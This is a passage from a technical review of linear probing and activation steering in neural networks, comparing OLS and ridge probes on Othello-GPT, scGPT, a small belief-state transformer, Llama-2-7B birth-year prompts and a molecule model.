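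| Shifted | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.82 |

The underestimated ceiling inflates the share by 0.22 on the training distribution and by 0.14 on the shifted data, which hides most of the difference between the two shares. The full set of models, including the nonlinear ones, gave estimates close to the exact values.

Regularisation is probably not the main reason for the low ridge ceiling. Uniform shrinkage alone would need k = 0.52 to lower it from 0.82 to 0.63, and cross-validation would be unlikely to choose such a strong penalty with ample data. Total precision is a nonlinear function of the inputs, which ridge can't reproduce from the features supplied. The transformer has done some of this nonlinear computation, so a ridge probe on its activations can in principle score higher than a ridge model on the input. An OLS fit with many examples would show how much of the shortfall comes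 from the penalty, but Garg does not report one.

With exact reference points, the recovered share instead comes out too low, because regularisation bias lowers the probe's score but not the reference points. The effect is small unless the shrinkage is severe. A uniform k of 0.9 lowers the probe's R² by 1%, whereas explaining the whole gap between 0.64 and 0.82 would take a k of about 0.53.

An underestimated floor also inflates the share, as Garg's analysis of Othello-GPT illustrates. This transformer learned to predict moves in the board game Othello, and researchers had probed it for the colour of the disc on each square. Garg's floor uses which player placed each disc but ignores that later moves flip discs to the other colour. The linear probe was right for about 74% of squares. A floor from decision trees was 80%, which gives a recovered share of −0.30, but a linear floor was only 76%,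 which gives −0.07. In this case both values support the same conclusion, that the linear probe provides no evidence of the flips. For a probe with a score between the two floors, the choice would decide the conclusion. (The spelling floor for New York places raises the same issue.)

Regularising only the probe can bias the recovered share downward. Garg applied his method to scGPT, a model trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells, and found recovered shares of 0.28 to 0.57 on four datasets. He concludes that scGPT only partially encodes the biological variability of genes. But the scGPT probes used only the top 64 principal components of the activations, while the floors and ceilings used all their features. If the dropped components contain information about the target, dropping them lowers the probe's score without changing the ceiling. Each dataset had at most 2,000 genes,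 so dropping components may also have reduced estimation error, and the net effect is unclear. Refitting the probes on all the activations with a tuned ridge penalty would show whether the low shares depend on the truncation.

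## Birth years and belief states under intervention

Researchers also use a probe's weights to change a network's output. If the weights point along the direction in which the network represents birth year, moving an activation along that direction should change the year the network gives. A probe can predict the year accurately and still fail this test. *Pretty Linear Liars*, a 2026 workshop paper by Emneby, Yocum and Allen, reports that unpenalised probes failed it almost completely in two networks. Probes with a well-chosen ridge penalty did nearly as well as directions trained on the effects of such edits, although the penalty made their predictions worse.

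### Two networks with known correct outputs

To judge an edit, we need to know what output should follow it. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer for which this output is known exactly. It has four layers and 64-dimensional activations, and it predicts the next symbol in sequences of A, B and C. A hidden Markov model generates these sequences by moving at random between states an observer can't see and emitting a symbol at each step.

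This process, called Mess3, has three states. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) explains its two parameters, one of which controls the transitions and the other how likely each state is to emit its own symbol. Here the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and emits that state's own symbol with probability 0.85.

An ideal observer's belief state is the probability it assigns to each of the three hidden states, given the symbols so far. After a single A, the belief is 0.85 for the state that prefers A and 0.075 for each of the others, and the next symbol is A with probability 0.67. Every belief implies its own next-symbol probabilities. Shai and colleagues did not edit the activations, but they found that OLS recovered the belief states from them, even when they fitted it on 20% of the data and tested it on the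 rest.

Emneby and colleagues tested a more realistic case by giving Llama-2-7B a set of 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". Everyone named was born between 1900 and 1999, so the next digit is the decade. The model's expected decade is the average of the digits 0 to 9, weighted by the probabilities it assigns to them. The probes predicted the birth year, standardised to a variance of 1, from the 4,096-dimensional layer-8 activation at the last token of the name.

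The names and dates came from *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024), which had already shown that editing the activations of Llama-2 models could change the birth years they gave. A usable direction therefore exists, and if a probe's direction has no effect, the probe has failed to find it.

### How the edits work

On Llama, the edit copies one coordinate from one person's activation to another's. Suppose that the base prompt is about someone born in the 1920s and the source prompt about someone born in the 1980s. For a direction v of length 1, the edit adds

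(v·a_source − v·a_base) v

to the base activation. The result matches the source along v and the base in every perpendicular direction. If the model uses v to represent birth year, its expected decade should move from about 2 toward 8. The intervention loss is the mean squared difference between the expected decade after the edit and the source's true decade.

This edit depends on the direction of the probe's weights, not their length, so uniform shrinkage has no effect on it. λ affects the edit only by shrinking some components more than others, which rotates the weights.

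For the small transformer, the researchers instead calculated the smallest edit that would change the probe's predicted belief by a chosen amount δ. For a probe with a single target and weights w, this edit is δw/‖w‖². Here the length of w does matter, as in steering with RAPTOR, because smaller weights make the edit longer.

For comparison, Emneby and colleagues also trained directions with distributed alignment search (DAS). *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method. DAS rotates the activations into new coordinates, swaps some of these between two inputs, rotates back, and compares the network's output with the output that the swap should produce. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation while the network stays fixed. The user chooses how many coordinates to swap, although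 *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a variant that learns this number. Emneby and colleagues swapped one coordinate for birth year and two for the belief state, whose three probabilities add up to 1.

DAS can also find directions that work by accident. Geiger and colleagues applied it to untrained random networks and found that it could manipulate their outputs once the hidden layer was far larger than the input. A low intervention loss therefore does not prove that the network normally uses the direction.

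### Why OLS gives quiet components large weights

The OLS weight along a principal component is the component's covariance with the target divided by its variance σ². With the shrinkage factor included, the ridge weight is

w = covariance/(σ² + λ/n)

Suppose that a component has nothing to do with the target. In a sample of n examples, chance still gives it a covariance, typically of size σσ_y/√n, where σ_y is the target's standard deviation. OLS divides this by σ², so the typical weight is

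σ_y/(σ√n)

which grows without limit as the component gets quieter. Ridge divides by at least λ/n, so its weight goes to zero instead.

The table applies this to 8,000 examples and a target with variance 1. The loud component has a variance of 4 and explains half of the target's variance. The quiet component has a variance of 0.0001, and its covariance with the target is only as large as chance typically produces.

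| Probe | Weight on loud component | Weight on quiet component | Angle from the loud component |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | 0.354 | 1.118 | 72° |
| Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.269 | 0.00009 | 0.02° |

The quiet component hardly affects the OLS predictions because its large weight multiplies tiny activations, and their product has only 1/8,000 of the target's variance. But the OLS direction depends only on the weights, and the quiet component dominates them, so swapping along that direction would transfer only 9% of the difference between two people along the loud component. Reducing the quiet weight to a tenth of the loud one would take about 8 million examples.

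Too strong a penalty can also make the direction worse. As λ grows, the weights become proportional to the covariances, and chance covariances are largest for the components with the most variance. The strongest component in Llama at this layer has a variance of 25,570, so chance alone would typically give it a covariance of 1.8, compared with 1.4 for the loud component in the example. At λ = 10,000, the Llama component's variance keeps its weight below 0.0001, but in the limit of very large λ, the component would turn the direction by about 52°. This may be why steering on Llama got worse again at the highest penalties.

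More data does not remove every misleading covariance. *Pretty Linear Liars* cites a 2014 brain-imaging result by Haufe and colleagues, who showed that a decoder can give a large weight to a channel that carries no signal. This happens, for example, when one channel contains the target plus noise and another contains only that noise, because subtracting the second from the first improves the prediction. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that factors that co-occur with a concept can contaminate its estimated direction, even if the network represents the concept linearly.

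The argument explains why OLS is likely to find a poor steering direction, but experiments are needed to show whether ridge finds a good one.

### Accurate probes that barely steer

Emneby and colleagues fitted ridge probes at about a dozen values of λ and kept the probe with the lowest intervention loss. In the table, probe loss is the mean squared error on the fitting data. For DAS, it is the error of a linear readout fitted to the learned direction or plane.

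| Network | Direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | OLS | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | OLS | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
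| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

On the small transformer, a plot of the OLS predictions reproduces the pattern of true belief states almost perfectly, but steering with OLS hardly changes the output. Although the ridge and DAS plots are visibly distorted, ridge has an intervention loss about 110 times lower than OLS.

On Llama, the OLS loss of 13.7 is the same as the loss with no edit. It corresponds to a typical error of 3.7 decades, which ridge reduces to 2.7 and DAS to 2.5, so both give only partial control. The ridge loss implies that the edits moved the expected decade, on average, at least 28% of the way to the source's decade. The true figure could be higher because scatter in the outputs also adds to the loss.

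On Llama, the ranking by probe loss is the exact reverse of the ranking by intervention loss. The DAS direction steers best, but a readout from it explains only 31% of the variance in birth year.

The variances and angles show why the OLS edits did nothing. A typical OLS edit was only 0.5% as long as a typical DAS edit when measured along the DAS direction, while a typical ridge edit was 61% as long.

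Ridge and DAS found similar directions, 26° apart, even though they had different objectives. Ridge fitted birth years without any edits, and the intervention results were used only to choose among the fitted probes. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly always within a few degrees of perpendicular, so the similarity is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Ridge also largely ignores Llama's strongest component, so it is not simply picking the strongest direction.

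### What it means for a direction to be inert

Emneby and colleagues call a direction causally inert if swapping its coordinate between inputs barely changes the output. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term "behavioral null-space" for the part of the activations that is irrelevant to the network's function. The OLS weights appear to lie mostly in such a null-space.

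In the small transformer, a single component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounts for 91.5% of the squared OLS weights. The activations come from the final layer normalisation, which subtracts each vector's mean and so leaves one direction with no variation except rounding error. If that direction is the high-weight component, most of the OLS weight fits rounding error. Deleting the component would probably not make the probe effective, because a DAS search restricted to the seven components with the largest weights, which account for over 99.9% of the squared weights, found no effective direction.

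The evidence on Llama is less complete. A DAS search among the 100 components with the largest OLS weights also found nothing effective, but these components account for only 34.8% of the squared weights. The researchers also found the components on half of the prompts and measured each one's covariance with birth year on the other half. For 3,976 of the 4,096, the covariance was within three standard errors of zero.

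Some of the 3,976 components could still be related to birth year. With 4,000 prompts, a component whose correlation with birth year is 0.04 would usually fall within this range. A hundred such components would together explain 16% of the variance in birth year.

Whether a direction counts as inert also depends on the size of the edit. The swaps use the natural differences between inputs, so they are tiny along a direction in which activations vary little. A typical swap moved Llama's activation by about 0.2 units along the OLS direction, compared with 2.8 along the ridge direction. The experiment therefore shows that natural variation along the OLS direction has little effect on the output, but a much larger edit might have an effect. Such an edit could also produce activations that never occur normally, and its effect would then be weak evidence about how the network works.

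### One penalty for prediction and another for steering

A probe can predict well on held-out data and still fail to steer. On the small transformer, OLS had a held-out loss of 0.00043 but did not steer, while the ridge probe that steered best had a loss of 0.0049. A researcher who chose between these two by held-out error would pick OLS.

On Llama, held-out error did show that OLS was overfitting. With probes fitted on 80% of the people and tested on the other 20%, the OLS loss rose from 0.05 on the fitting set to 0.38 on the test set, while the ridge loss rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. Ridge was therefore better at both tasks, but λ = 10,000 was probably too strong for the best predictions.

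We can estimate how much error this penalty adds from the reported losses. If the best possible linear probe had a loss of 0.14, standard formulas for OLS with 4,096 dimensions would give a training loss of 0.068 with 8,000 people, and a training loss of 0.050 and a held-out loss of 0.39 with 6,400 people. The reported values are 0.067, 0.05 and 0.38, so 0.14 is a good estimate. The ridge probe's held-out loss is 0.14 higher than that of the best linear probe. Its training and held-out losses are only 0.01 apart, so estimation error explains very little of this excess. About 0.13 of it must be squared bias from the penalty, which is nearly half of the ridge probe's held-out loss.

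These figures also imply that the ridge probe's response slope is between about 0.53 and 0.73, depending on how unequally the penalty shrinks the signal. The ideal probe's slope would be 0.86. For people born 40 years before the mean birth year, the ideal probe's predictions would average 34 years before the mean, and the ridge probe's only 21 to 29 years before it.

Rescaling the readout can improve the measurements without changing the steering direction. A researcher fits the ridge probe, calculates v·a for each example, and regresses the target on this single number without a penalty. In the example with one loud and one quiet component, ridge finds the right direction but shrinks predictions by 24%, which multiplying the centred predictions by 1.31 corrects. Rescaling also corrects the length of the edit when the probe determines that length, as in the small transformer.

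For the Llama probe, rescaling could lower the held-out loss from 0.28 to almost 0.14 if the shrinkage is uniform. If the shrinkage is very unequal, as in the two-component simulation, rescaling would achieve little. The DAS direction, for example, has a loss of 0.69 even with the best rescaling. In that case it is better to fit one probe for measurement, with λ chosen by held-out error, and another for steering, with λ chosen by intervention loss.

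Other studies have also found that the direction that predicts best is not always the best for steering. Heinzerling and Inui used partial least squares to find directions for Karl Popper's birth year in Llama-2-13B. The size of the edit had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the year the model gave along the first component, the one most strongly related to birth year, and 0.98 along the fifth. Modell read release dates with ridge weights but steered along directions from the final regression in his Manifold Probe. For a single fixed target, that regression gives the direction that ridge approaches as λ goes to infinity.

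Prediction scores may give no guidance on choosing λ. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), the AUC of a probe for false statements by a language model varied by at most 0.8% while the penalty varied by a factor of 10,000. Steering along the probe's direction, at one layer and one token position, did not correct the model's answers. A flat AUC does not show that the direction stayed the same, because low-variance components can change the direction of the weights substantially with little effect on the scores. RAPTOR has the same problem when its directions are used for steering, because it chooses λ by validation accuracy.

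Choosing λ by intervention requires a known correct output for each edit. The source's birth decade provides one here, but for concepts such as honesty the correct output is much less clear.

### How far the results extend

Emneby and colleagues fitted and evaluated the probes behind their main results on the same data. They also chose λ by the intervention loss they report, which makes the ridge result look slightly better than it would on new pairs of people, but choosing among a dozen candidates can't plausibly explain a fall from 13.7 to 7.1. The DAS result may overstate performance more than the ridge result does, because DAS involves adjusting thousands of values to reduce this same loss. The researchers chose layer 8 because ridge steered best there, so they did not look for the best layer for OLS.

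The evidence covers one language model and one property, and the 8,000 prompts provide only two examples per dimension, very few for OLS. With far more names, the chance weights would shrink and OLS might steer better. Plentiful data was not enough in the small transformer, although rounding error may have played a large part.

The intervention loss also doesn't measure side effects. When Heinzerling and Inui edited Llama-2-7B along a direction for one property, the rank correlation between the edit and the model's answer averaged 0.65 for that property and 0.53 for other properties. Some overlap is reasonable, since people born later also tend to die later. But a direction that shifts birth years correctly may also shift unrelated numbers, and a test of only the birth decade would miss this.

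### A molecular study that steered with OLS

*Molecules Meet Language* recommends the opposite choice, OLS, for steering because a penalty can shrink or rotate the probe's direction. Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues trained a transformer to compress written descriptions of molecules into vectors of 256 numbers and to reconstruct the molecules from those vectors. They then fitted probes for chemical properties, moved the vectors along the OLS probes' directions, and measured the properties of the decoded molecules. Averaged over 14 properties, the R² of their main model was 0.707 with OLS and 0.741 with ridge.

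Starting from 50 molecules, the researchers moved along the OLS directions and steadily increased the typical values of several properties, including polar surface area and the tendency to dissolve in fat. But they never steered with ridge directions, so their results don't show that OLS steers better than ridge.

| | Small transformer | Llama-2-7B | Molecule model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 64 | 4,096 | 256 |
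| Examples per dimension | About 150 | 2 | About 2,500 |
| Size of edit | Calculated from the probe | Natural difference between two people | Fixed steps |
| Steering with OLS | Almost no effect | No improvement | Steady change in several properties |
| Steering with ridge | Close to the correct output | Loss roughly halved | Not tested |

The amount of data probably explains much of the difference. With 635,522 training molecules, estimation error in OLS adds only 0.04% of the noise variance, so chance covariances have little influence on the direction OLS finds. Ridge with an ordinary penalty would find nearly the same direction.

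The same calculation casts doubt on the reported advantage of ridge in prediction. Removing an estimation error this small can't raise R² by 0.034, so the gain more likely comes from some other difference between the two fits. For a simpler model in the same study, the OLS and ridge scores differ by less than 0.005 on every property that appears in both comparisons.

The edits also differed. Elabid and colleagues moved the compressed vectors up to 150 units along either direction, whether its variance was low or high, whereas the swaps on Llama barely moved the vectors along a low-variance direction.

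Refitting both probes on about 500 molecules would lower the ratio of examples to dimensions to that of the Llama experiment. OLS and ridge should then give clearly different directions. Steering with each direction, using both fixed steps and natural swaps, would separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the edit size.
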